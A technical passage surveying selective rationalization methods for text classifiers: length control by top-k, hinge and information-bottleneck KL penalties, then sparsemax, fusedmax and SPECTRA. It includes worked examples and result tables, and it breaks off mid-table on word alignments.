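Spans are much easier to read than separate words. Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the readability of rationales from 100 film reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. Rationales from Lei and colleagues' model averaged 4.17 as spans and 2.90 as separate words. Random spans averaged 3.80 and random words 2.07, so most of the benefit comes from contiguity rather than the choice of text. On MultiRC, workers found the model's spans fairly readable, at 3.63, but judged only 57% of the answers correctly from them, compared with 65% from random spans.

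Forcing the length after training gives the predictor inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the generator has collapsed to selecting everything, the predictor has learned from full texts and now receives a fifth of each. The generator's scores are also all close to 1, so their order may mean little. If the generator has collapsed to selecting nothing, the predictor has learned little beyond how common each label is. Even in a model that hasn't collapsed, a fixed length adds words that the generator rejected or removes some that the predictor relied on.

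FRESH avoids this problem because its predictor trains on rationales cut by the same rule. Some of its advantage in the table may therefore reflect the mismatch in the joint models rather than better selection. If a joint model's rationales have to be cut to a set length, freezing the generator and retraining the predictor on the shortened rationales can reduce the mismatch. Some selectors instead enforce the length limit during selection, so it applies in both training and testing.

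The choice of k can be arbitrary. Jain and colleagues used the average length of the human annotations, rounded to the nearest ten percent, or 20% where there were no annotations. For Movies this gave 30%, in line with the 31% of the text that annotators marked in the test set. But annotators marked only 9% of the text in the training set and 7% in the development set, either of which would have given a k of 10%.

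### An average target or a limit per text

A Lagrangian target of 10% applies to the average over many texts, so the model can select 3% of a review with one telling phrase and 25% of one that describes the beer at length. A top-k rule selects the same share of every text, and the hinge penalizes selecting more than that share of any text.

A model can meet a target for average length while leaving some texts with no rationale. In the constructed example with two phrases, selecting ten words in every text gives a squared error of 0.018. Selecting twenty words in half the texts and none in the other half lowers the average error to 0.0145. The average length is the same, so this solution also meets the target that the multiplier enforces. A builder can detect the problem by checking the distribution of lengths and counting the empty rationales.

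The average selection rate also depends on how it is computed. If a model selects 20 words from a 50-word review and 10 words from a 250-word review, the mean of the two rates is 22%, but the model selected only 10% of all the words. A 10% rate reported for another model could be either kind of average.

Jain and colleagues compared a fixed budget per text with a budget shared across the dataset for FRESH. In the shared version, each text first received a minimum share, and the rest of the budget went to the highest-scoring words anywhere in the dataset. They conclude that the results of the two versions did not differ significantly. Their figures support this for the top-k words, but for contiguous spans, five of the ten comparisons have p-values below 0.05, and the fixed share did better in all five. The largest difference is 4.3 points of F1, on AgNews. A limit per text is therefore the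 safer default for contiguous rationales, while a model that selects separate words can use either kind of budget.

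## Controlling length with an information bottleneck objective

Paranjape and colleagues put the desired selection rate into the loss as a fixed probability π, instead of using a hinge penalty, whose weight still has to be found by search, or a Lagrange multiplier, which has to be adjusted constantly during training. They derived this loss from the information bottleneck, a criterion for compressing data. The loss controls length, but the derivation drops the term that measures compression.

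### From mutual information to a trainable loss

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, looks for a representation Z of an input X that keeps what is needed to predict a label Y and little else. It relies on mutual information, written I(X, Z), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. The unit here is the nat, and learning the outcome of a fair coin flip is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training should minimize

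I(X, Z) − β · I(Z, Y)

where β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. In a rationale model, capital Z is the masked text, while small z remains the mask.

Computing either term exactly would require averaging over all possible texts. The usual remedy, which *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes, is to optimize bounds on them. The first bound concerns prediction:

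I(Z, Y) ≥ E[ log p(y | x, z) ] + H(Y)

Here p(y | x, z) is the predictor's output and H(Y) is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty before anyone reads the text. Training cannot change H(Y), so minimizing the ordinary prediction loss is enough to increase I(Z, Y).

The second bound concerns compression. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal:

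I(X, Z) ≤ E[ KL( p(Z | x) ‖ r(Z) ) ]

The distribution r is called the prior, and it must not depend on the text. In most applications Z is a vector of numbers and r is a normal distribution. Nobody can read such a vector, so Paranjape and colleagues let Z be the text with some sentences masked. The generator independently selects each sentence j with probability pⱼ, and the prior selects every sentence with the same probability π. The divergence for one sentence xⱼ then has two parts:

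KL(pⱼ ‖ π) − pⱼ · log p(xⱼ)

Paranjape and colleagues treat the second part as a constant and drop it. Their training loss is

E[ −log p(y | x, z) ] + β · Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π), summed over all sentences j

In this loss, β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β gives more weight to compression, whereas in the original formula it gave more weight to prediction. The masks come from Gumbel-Softmax gates because REINFORCE was unstable in the paper's experiments.

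### What the KL term penalizes

For a single sentence, the KL term is

KL(p ‖ π) = p · ln(p/π) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.1, the term is 0 at p = 0.1, about 0.51 at p = 0.5 and 2.30 at p = 1. It is 0.105 at p = 0, so even a certain rejection adds slightly to the loss. For a text of ten sentences, the table compares the term with a hinge penalty that starts at 10% of the text.

| Generator's probabilities | Expected sentences selected | Expected share above 10% (hinge) | KL term |
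|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every sentence | 1 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 1 for one sentence, 0 for nine | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 0 for every sentence | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 1 for every sentence | 10 | 90% | 23.0 |

Someone who sets π to 0.1 presumably wants the generator to clearly select one sentence out of ten. That selection incurs a penalty of 3.25, while assigning all ten sentences a probability of 0.1 incurs none. The hinge penalizes the second generator more than the first.

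Rearranging the formula shows why:

KL(p ‖ π) = p · ln((1 − π)/π) − H(p) − ln(1 − π)

The first part is a sparsity penalty, also called a norm penalty, on the expected number of selected sentences. π determines its weight, which is ln 9, or 2.20, when π is 0.1. The second part subtracts H(p), the entropy of a coin flip with probability p, which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Subtracting it rewards the generator for selecting at random. The last part is a constant.

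How far the bonus holds back a confident selection depends on β. Suppose that one sentence decides a balanced two-way label. The prediction loss is 0 if the generator selects that sentence and 0.69, the loss from guessing, if it does not. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) · exp(0.69/β)

With π = 0.1, the best probability for the decisive sentence is 0.18 when β = 1 and 0.99 when β = 0.1.

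Paranjape and colleagues fixed β at 1 because their results were not very sensitive to it. The fixed selection rate at test time may explain this, since a decisive sentence with a probability of 0.18 still ranks first if the others are at 0.10. During training, however, the generator would leave that sentence out of 82% of its binary draws, so the predictor would rarely learn from it. Fractional gates soften this effect. Plotting the learned probabilities is still worthwhile, as is lowering β if they all stay close to π.

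*DirMoE* (2026) uses the same KL term to limit how many specialized subnetworks process each input. It replaces the term with a penalty on the squared difference between the number selected and a target. A rationale model could use this penalty too. With a target of one, the penalty would be zero for one certain selection and nine certain rejections.

### How much of the information argument survives

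A mask of all ones is independent of the text because it is the same for every text, yet it gives the predictor the whole input. Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid the problem by fixing π at a small value. In the example above, the penalty for selecting all ten sentences is 23.0 when π is 0.1, but it would be almost zero if π were close to 1.

The cause is the term that Paranjape and colleagues dropped. The information content of a sentence is −log p(xⱼ), so −pⱼ · log p(xⱼ) measures how much information passes through the mask when the generator selects it. They replace the average of this term with π · H(X), which does not depend on the generator. They state one assumption for this step, that the selection probability is uncorrelated with log p(x). The step also requires the average selection probability to equal π already, which is what the loss is supposed to achieve.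 When the generator changes its selection rate, the dropped term changes too.

The dropped term may also be much larger than what remains. If a sentence carries 50 nats of information, selecting it with certainty adds 52.3 nats to the full bound but only 2.3 to the trained loss.

*Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler, 2019), which masks parts of images, kept such a term and estimated it with a variational autoencoder. The model was very sensitive to β. The mask kept the whole image when β was too small and vanished when β was large. Dropping the term makes training easier to control, because a large β then drives the selection rate to π instead of zero.

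The sum of the KL terms, averaged over texts, is an upper bound on the mutual information between the text and the mask. The loss therefore limits how much the positions of the selected words can reveal about the text, but not how much the words themselves reveal.

Even the limit on the pattern is too loose to prevent the generator from encoding the label. Encoding a binary label takes at most 0.69 nats, and selecting one of ten sentences with certainty already gives a KL penalty of 3.25 nats. A generator that selects the first sentence for positive reviews and the second for negative ones has the same KL penalty as one that selects real evidence.

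An additional experiment by Paranjape and colleagues shows how much depends on fixing π. They let the model learn π and restored the term π · H(X), treating H(X) as a constant to tune. The model then selected 45% of the sentences on Movies and 14% on FEVER, close to the hand-tuned settings of 40% and 20%. They report 98% and 96% for what appears to be the same objective without the restored term. When they used the hinge and made the target learnable, the target rose to 99% and 98%. The restored term is proportional to the selection rate, so tuning H(X) again means tuning the weight of a length penalty.

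Later work has tried to justify the compression claim differently. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that a small Bernoulli prior limits the expected number of active dimensions in a representation, and that inactive dimensions carry no information. This holds if the selection rate falls to the prior, but any length penalty that reaches the same rate would limit the information in the same way. *ASSS* (2026), a method for reducing datasets, skips the KL term and approximates I(X, Z) by the expected selection rate.

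*Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026) uses separate penalties for compression and length. Its model diagnoses patients from EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain. It selects parts of the recording, encodes them as a random vector and classifies from that vector. A KL term against a normal prior compresses the vector, and a sparsity penalty shortens the selection. Because the classifier has no other input, the KL term bounds how much information from the recording can affect the prediction, at least for the random vectors that the model uses in training.

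### Comparison with norm penalties

Paranjape and colleagues compared their objective with a plain norm penalty, a hinge and no length penalty. Every version used BERT-base and Gumbel-Softmax gates. They tested on BeerAdvocate's appearance ratings and five ERASER tasks. At test time, each version had to select the same share π of the sentences. The table gives token F1 in percent, averaged over five seeds.

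| Dataset | π | No penalty | Plain norm | Hinge | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 35.7 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 20.8 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 24.9 |
| Movies | 0.40 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.20 | 48.2 | 28.6 | 49.3 | 53.1 |

On all six datasets, the KL term gives the best agreement with human rationales and better predictions than either norm penalty. The paper reports no spread over seeds, so the 1.1-point lead on FEVER could be chance, but a lead on all six datasets is less likely to be chance.

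The absolute scores are less impressive. Paranjape and colleagues also list token F1 for the full-context model, apparently counting the whole text as its rationale. It scores 35.1 on Movies and 29.1 on MultiRC, higher than any of the four trained selectors. The version without a penalty also beats the plain norm on four of the six datasets, because the rule at test time shortens its rationales anyway and its generator only needs to rank the sentences well.

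That rule puts the hinge penalty at a disadvantage. Paranjape and colleagues sampled masks from the trained generators and measured how much text the masks selected before any cut.

| Dataset | Target | Hinge | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Movies | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| BoolQ | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The KL term comes within two points of the target on every dataset. The hinge often ends up far below it because it sets only an upper limit. On BoolQ, where a passage has at most 25 sentences, the hinge model selected about one sentence on its own but had to select five at test time. The same mismatch between training and testing affected Jain and colleagues' joint models.

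Hitting the target on average also doesn't show that the generator has learned what to select. A generator that ignored the text and gave every sentence a probability of 0.2 would select 20% on average. Paranjape and colleagues take the larger variance in rationale length under the KL term as a sign that the model adapts to each text. On FEVER, the variance was 1.24, compared with 0.94 for the hinge. But selecting each of ten sentences independently with a probability of 0.2 would give a variance of 1.6, so a higher variance could equally come from random selection. The token F1 scores are better evidence that the generator learned what to select.

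Paranjape and colleagues trained without human annotations but used them for tuning, choosing π and the norm weights by how well the rationales overlapped with those of annotators on the development set. BeerAdvocate has annotations only for its test set, so they tuned on that, and the scores there are probably too high. On Movies, they chose a π of 0.40, although annotators marked only 7% of the development text.

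They also varied other parts of the model:

- **Words instead of sentences.** The KL term kept its lead over the hinge. The overlap score, which counts a selected span as correct if its intersection with an annotated span is at least a tenth of their union, was 52.1 against 48.9 on Movies and 27.0 against 25.7 on MultiRC.
- **Kumaraswamy gates.** Most of the advantage on Movies disappeared, with overlap scores of 21.5 for the KL term and 21.0 for the hinge. With Bernoulli gates the scores were 21.8 and 18.3. On FEVER, the KL term led by 2.5 points with Kumaraswamy gates and by 0.6 with Bernoulli gates.
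- **Different values of π on FEVER.** Larger values improved accuracy and lowered agreement with the short human rationales. The KL model predicted better than the hinge model throughout.

The beer experiment is now difficult to repeat. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), the dataset is no longer available to researchers because BeerAdvocate asked for its removal.

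### Other priors and later tests

*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) sets the prior π to 0.5, which does not favour short selections. The sparsity weight ln((1 − π)/π) is then zero, leaving only the entropy term, which rewards probabilities near 0.5. The model learns one probability for each word in the vocabulary, whatever the context, and multiplies the word's embedding by this probability at test time. The mask therefore indicates which words matter but hides none completely.

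Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, went further and used a prior of 0.7 to find the parts of a graph that determine its label. With this prior, the KL term is 0.36 for an edge that is certain to be kept and 1.20 for one that is certain to be removed, so it no longer shortens the selection. Instead, it makes the model drop edges at random, and the prediction loss pushes the probability of keeping an edge towards 1 only if the edge matters. Miao and colleagues then rank the edges by this probability. They found that priors between 0.5 and 0.9 generally worked well and that the KL term identified the relevant edges better than a sparsity penalty.

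One could try the same approach on text, training with a high prior and using a short top-k selection afterwards. But the predictor would then train on most of the text and have to predict from a fraction of it, the mismatch that hurt the hinge models.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the information bottleneck recovers exactly the part of the graph that determines the label. Their proof assumes that, apart from independent noise, the label identifies this part uniquely. A sentiment label doesn't meet this condition, because thousands of phrases can make a review positive.

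The KL term also does not distinguish evidence from a coincidental correlation. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained word-level models with BERT on beer reviews and selected 10% of the words at test time. The KL objective reached a token F1 of 26.8 on appearance, 30.1 on aroma and 23.6 on palate, compared with 20.0, 27.6 and 22.8 for Lei and colleagues' design. Zhang and colleagues then inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of each training and validation review, so that the mark matched the label 80% of the time. The KL model selected 97.6% of these marks on aroma and 23.2% on palate. The KL term penalizes selecting a comma as much as selecting "stale", and in these data the comma was also a good predictor.

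Zhang and colleagues kept the sparsity constraint and added a term that rewards selecting words whose removal changes the prediction. This lowered the share of inserted marks selected to 37.9% on aroma and 3.0% on palate. It also raised token F1 on the original reviews to 39.0 for aroma, with smaller gains on the other two aspects.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether such models ignore misleading text. They added one sentence to each test passage, such as "Jason Bourne was unmarried" for the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married. On FEVER, the KL model lost 5.2 points of accuracy and a full-text classifier lost 12.8. On hotel reviews, where the added sentence called a car or a carpet clean or filthy, the KL model lost 34.8 points and the classifier lost 20.2. The KL model had learned to select words such as "dirty" regardless of what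 they described.

Some of the damage on FEVER may come from the fixed selection rate. Chen and colleagues set π to 0.4 there, twice the value that Paranjape and colleagues used, so the model had to select 40% of the sentences even when one was enough. When the misleading sentence came at the start of the passage, the model selected it in 56% of cases. Its accuracy was 91.1% when it selected the evidence without the misleading sentence and 83.3% when it selected both.

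## Selecting without sampling: sparsemax, fusedmax and structured selectors

A generator can avoid sampling by computing the mask directly from its word scores, so a given text always produces the same mask. Sparsemax and its structured relatives allow mask entries between 0 and 1 but set many of them to exactly 0. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 instead would make the gradient almost always zero, as it is with binary draws. The gradients of sparsemax and its relatives contain no sampling noise, and the structured versions can also enforce a length limit.

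### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed sparsemax as a replacement for softmax. Both turn a list of scores into weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Softmax gives every word a positive weight, however low its score, so it never hides a word. Sparsemax returns the weights p that lie closest to the scores s:

sparsemax(s) = the p that minimizes Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ)², with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

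The allowed weights form the probability simplex, which for three words is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The scores usually lie outside the triangle, and the nearest point in it is often on an edge or at a corner, where some weights are exactly zero.

The solution subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
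2. Find the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th score is greater than the sum of the top k scores.
3. Set τ to that sum minus 1, divided by k.
4. Set each weight to max(0, sᵢ − τ).

For example, four words might have scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5. The test succeeds for k = 2, because 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 is greater than 1.8. It fails for k = 3, because 1.3 is less than 1.9, and it also fails for k = 4. The threshold is therefore (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.

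Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 makes them 10, 8, 1 and −5. The threshold is then 9, and only the first word remains.

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entmax is a family of such functions with a parameter α. It equals softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. At α = 1.5, it removes fewer words than sparsemax. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) tried sparsemax and 1.5-entmax as word selectors and counted every word with a non-zero weight as part of the explanation.

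### Exact gradients, but not for every word

As long as the set of selected words stays the same, the sparsemax weights are a linear function of the scores, so backpropagation can compute their derivatives exactly. In the example, raising the first score from 1.0 to 1.1 raises the threshold to 0.45 and changes the weights to 0.65 and 0.35.

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of word i. At temperature 1, the derivative with respect to the word's score is

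gᵢ − (average of g over the selected words), if word i has a non-zero weight

and zero for all other words. If g is −0.3 for the first word and −0.1 for the second, the two scores get gradients of −0.1 and +0.1. Training then lowers the second word's score, even though giving this word more weight would also reduce the loss. The weights sum to 1, so the words compete, and the first word helps more.

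The formula also shows that the gradient is zero when sparsemax selects just one word, because the average then equals that word's own derivative. At temperature 0.1, the generator therefore learns nothing from the example text, even if it selected the wrong word. It can still improve because it shares its weights across texts, and sparsemax may select several words in other texts. But sparsemax never produces a different selection for the same text without a change in the weights, as REINFORCE and random gates occasionally do.

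The gradient is exact for the model with fractional weights, not for one with binary masks. Sparsemax therefore trains the predictor on inputs that differ from a plain selection of words, as an unrounded random gate does.

### Why sparsemax cannot set the length

The number of words sparsemax selects depends on the gaps between their scores. In the example, it selects one word at temperatures up to 0.2, two up to 1.6, three up to 3.4 and all four above that. For a different text with scores of 1.0, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, it selects two words at temperature 0.1 and four at temperature 1. Raising the temperature generally makes rationales longer, but no single temperature selects two words from every text.

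The usual sparsity penalty on the sum of the weights does not help either, because the weights always sum to 1 and the penalty is the same for every selection. Penalizing the number of non-zero weights would distinguish between selections, but this number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

The sparsemax model in Guerreiro and Martins' experiments accordingly selected different shares of the text in each dataset, averaging 17% of the words in SST sentences, 11% in beer reviews and 2% in IMDB reviews. Because the weights sum to 1, words in longer rationales also have smaller weights on average. If sparsemax selects 30 words, their average weight is 0.033, so the predictor receives embeddings scaled to about 3% of their original size on average.

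### Attention that hides nothing

Treviso and Martins compared sparse attention with the sampled models of Lei and colleagues (Bernoulli) and Bastings and colleagues (HardKuma). The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row shows a linear classifier that ignores word order.

| Classifier | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 86.2 | 91.8 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 86.1 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 75.7 |
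| Sparsemax attention | 86.3 | 91.5 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| Bernoulli masks | 82.0 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| HardKuma masks | 84.1 | 91.1 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| Linear bag of words | 82.5 | 89.0 | 95.6 | 68.8 |

Sparse attention barely reduces accuracy, while the Bernoulli model does worse than the linear classifier on SST and IMDB. But the comparison favours attention, because these classifiers apply it to the outputs of a recurrent network that has already processed the whole text. Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is a simpler alternative to sampled rationales. It is easier to train, but in this form it does not restrict which words the predictor can use.

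Guerreiro and Martins instead multiply the predictor's input embeddings by the sparsemax weights. This restores the guarantee that a word with zero weight cannot reach the predictor directly.

Treviso and Martins also used sparsemax to train a generator that explains an existing classifier. The generator reads the text and passes some of its words, without their order, to a linear predictor that has to reproduce the classifier's decision. Since the generator sometimes receives that decision as input, the two networks could learn a code, such as selecting "the" for every positive review. Treviso and Martins therefore excluded common function words from the selection and withheld the decision from the generator part of the time. By the end of training, the generator received it in only 20% of cases.

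The ban on function words would be easy to add to an ordinary rationale model. It would block the crudest codes, but not the sentiment words in Zheng and colleagues' disguised model.

### Fusedmax and contiguous text

Sparsemax ignores word order, so its selection can be scattered across the text. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, add a term for the differences between neighbouring weights, known as total variation:

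fusedmax(s) = the p that minimizes ½ Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ Σ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ|, with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

This is the contiguity penalty of Lei and colleagues applied to fractional weights. In their model it is part of the training loss, whereas fusedmax minimizes it every time it computes a mask. The computation takes two exact steps. The first smooths the scores, ignoring the constraints on the weights, and the second applies sparsemax to the result. Raising λ has the following effect on the four example scores:

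| λ | Smoothed scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 1.1 or more | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

At λ = 0.5, fusedmax selects a two-word phrase with equal weights, as its designers intended. At 0.7, the smoothing raises the scores of the last two words enough that they also enter the rationale, and from 1.1 upward the whole text becomes one group.

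The closer the scores are to each other, the lower the λ needed to give every word the same weight. For scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, a λ of 0.05 is enough. Niculae and Blondel recommend a default of 0.1, which would select this whole text. An untrained generator often produces nearly equal scores, so training may start with every word selected.

It is also difficult for the generator to leave the state in which all the words form a single group. In that state, raising one score raises the smoothed value of every word by the same amount, which sparsemax then subtracts, so the weights do not change. The prediction loss on that text therefore has zero gradient with respect to the scores and does not train the generator to favor any word over another.

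This may explain the results of Guerreiro and Martins, who set λ to 0.7 and used temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 in training. The average share of text that fusedmax selected ranged from 14% to 100% across training runs on SST, and from 3% to 98% on beer reviews. They also attribute the problem to similar weights across the text.

A contiguous selection can miss the evidence. Niculae and Blondel tested fusedmax as attention on a premise about a band playing at a concert while the attendants dance, paired with the hypothesis "No one is dancing." They praise fusedmax for identifying the segment "band is playing", but the contradiction comes from the words about the attendants.

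### SPECTRA's scores and budget

Guerreiro and Martins designed SPECTRA to control both length and contiguity. Their generator gives each word a score sᵢ, which can be negative. A binary mask z then has the total score

score(z) = Σ sᵢ·zᵢ + r · Σ zᵢ·zᵢ₊₁, with Σ zᵢ ≤ B

The first sum adds up the scores of the selected words. The second adds a reward r for each pair of neighbouring words that are both selected. The mask may select at most B words, a budget that SPECTRA sets as a percentage of the text's length. It may select fewer, since adding a word with a negative score can lower the total.

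Suppose four words have scores of 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the budget is two. Without a reward, the best mask selects the first and last words, for a total of 1.5. With a reward of r = 0.2, the first two words total 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, so the best mask selects them instead.

Guerreiro and Martins set the reward r to only 0.001 or 0.005. Unless the generator's scores are also very small, rewards of this size affect the choice only between selections that are almost tied. They observe that SPECTRA usually leaves out function words inside passages that annotators marked in full. A larger reward would be the obvious way to get complete phrases.

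### Making the budget differentiable

The best binary mask changes in jumps as the scores change, so it has no useful gradient. SPECTRA therefore lets each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and subtracts a quadratic term:

maximize score(z) − ½ Σ zᵢ²

Without an adjacency reward, this is the same as minimizing Σ (zᵢ − sᵢ)². Sparsemax has the same objective but requires the entries to sum to 1, whereas here each entry can be anything from 0 to 1 and the sum can be anything up to B. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) gives the solution for such a budget. The method first clips the scores, so that negative scores become 0 and scores above 1 become 1. If the clipped scores sum to at most B, they are the mask. Otherwise, the method subtracts a common threshold from the original scores before clipping them, with the threshold chosen so that the sum is exactly B.

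For the scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 at temperature 0.1 and B = 2, the scaled scores are 10, 8, 1 and −5. Clipping gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which sums to 3 and exceeds the budget. Any threshold from 1 to 7 then gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 0). Sparsemax selected only the first word at this temperature because its weights may not sum to more than 1.

At temperature 1, the same budget gives the mask (1.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0). Its entries sum to 1.9, so it is within the budget, yet three words reach the predictor. The budget limits the sum of the mask's entries, which equals the number of selected words only if every entry is 0 or 1.

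*SparseMAP* (2018) also describes the fractional mask as a weighted average of a few valid binary masks. Here the average could be 80% (1, 1, 0, 0), 10% (1, 0, 1, 0) and 10% (1, 0, 0, 0). Each mask selects at most two words, but their average reveals three. In general, SparseMAP finds the average by repeatedly searching for the best binary mask and adjusting the scores after each search. The adjacency reward is easy to add because it only changes which mask each search returns.

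Santos and colleagues use SparseMAP in their pooling layer, where each valid structure is a set of k words. This lets them control the number of words.

LP-SparseMAP extends the method to combinations of constraints that are too complicated to search directly. It divides the problem into parts, called factors, each with its own copy of the mask entries it shares with others. The algorithm solves each factor separately, averages the copies and adjusts the scores to reduce the remaining differences between them. It repeats these steps until the copies match or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. SPECTRA puts all the constraints for selecting words into a single factor, so it needs only one round and LP-SparseMAP reduces to SparseMAP.

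### Finding the best mask, and what it costs

Each search for the best binary mask uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution one word at a time instead of checking every possible mask. After each word, it stores the best total for each number of selected words, separately for masks that include the latest word and masks that do not. The two cases are separate because selecting the next word adds the adjacency reward only if the latest word is also selected.

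The table shows these totals for the scores 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, with r = 0.2 and B = 2. It omits the empty mask, whose total is always zero.

| After word | One selected, latest left out | One selected, latest included | Two selected, latest left out | Two selected, latest included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | – | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

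The 1.6 in the second row is the sum of the first word's total of 1.0, the second word's score of 0.4 and the reward of 0.2. In the last row, 1.6 is still the highest total, and tracing it back gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 0).

For L words and a budget of B, the table has about 2LB entries, and each takes a fixed amount of work. The search time therefore grows in proportion to L times B, written O(LB). If the budget is a fixed percentage of the text, doubling the length also doubles B, and the search takes four times as long.

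Guerreiro and Martins report these average training times per pass over the data, in seconds:

| Method | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10 | 165 | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| HardKuma | 18 | 180 | 120 | 75 | 220 |
| Sparsemax | 15 | 165 | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| SPECTRA | 20 | 300 | 600 | 85 | 550 |

SPECTRA adds little time on SST's short sentences, but on IMDB it takes five times as long as sparsemax. At 25 passes, the maximum that Guerreiro and Martins allowed, an IMDB run would take a little over four hours with SPECTRA and 50 minutes with sparsemax. That is still manageable, and a deterministic method may save time if it needs fewer repeated runs and less tuning.

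### Fractional in training, nearly binary in testing

SPECTRA uses a temperature of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 in training. At these temperatures, words whose scores are far from the cutoff get mask entries of exactly 0 or 1, and only words close to it get fractional entries. If the third word in the example scored 0.75 instead of 0.1, the mask at temperature 0.1 and B = 2 would be (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0).

Only the two words with fractional entries receive a gradient. If raising the third entry would reduce the loss faster than raising the second, training raises the third word's score and lowers the second's. This concentrates learning on words about to enter or leave the rationale. But when every entry is 0 or 1, as in the original example, the generator gets no gradient from the text. A lower temperature makes training masks more like real selections, but it also makes texts with no gradient more common.

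For validation and testing, Guerreiro and Martins lower the temperature to 0.001. The mask (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0) then becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), so the predictor receives the second word at full strength and the third not at all. As with rounded HardKuma gates, this input differs from the training input. Using the low temperature in validation too is sensible because it selects the version of the model that works best with nearly binary masks.

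The same remedy does not work for sparsemax, which would reduce almost every rationale to a single word at a temperature of 0.001. A model that uses sparsemax must either keep the fractional weights at test time or convert them to a binary mask by another rule.

SPECTRA is a good alternative to HardKuma for selecting words under a strict length limit. Its budget applies to each text rather than to an average and requires no Lagrange multiplier. Guerreiro and Martins found that its results varied less between seeds than those of the sampled methods, although HardKuma agreed better with annotators on hotel reviews. HardKuma is also easier to implement and much faster on long texts.

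### Alignments between two texts

A structured selector can choose pairs of words as well as single words. In natural language inference, SPECTRA scores every pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, and the mask becomes a table with one entry per pair. An entry of 1 links the two words. Guerreiro and Martins tested three sets of rules:

- Each premise word has exactly one link, and each hypothesis word has at most one.
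- Every word in either sentence has at most one link.
- Every word has at most one link, and the whole alignment has at most four links on SNLI or six on MNLI, a more varied inference dataset.

The first set is impossible to satisfy when the premise is longer than the hypothesis. For example, a 14-word premise would need 14 links, but an 8-word hypothesis allows only 8. The second set avoids this problem.

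In the standard version of the model, as in Bastings and colleagues' sparse attention, an unlinked premise word still contributes its own vector. Guerreiro and Martins therefore also trained a version they call faithful, in which premise words do not contribute their own vectors. The classifier still receives the hypothesis, but it receives information about the premise only through the links.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over three seeds. The last row shows results for a sampled method that adds random noise to the pair scores before aligning the words.

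| Alignment rule | SNLI, standard | SNLI, faithful | MNLI, standard | MNLI, faithful |
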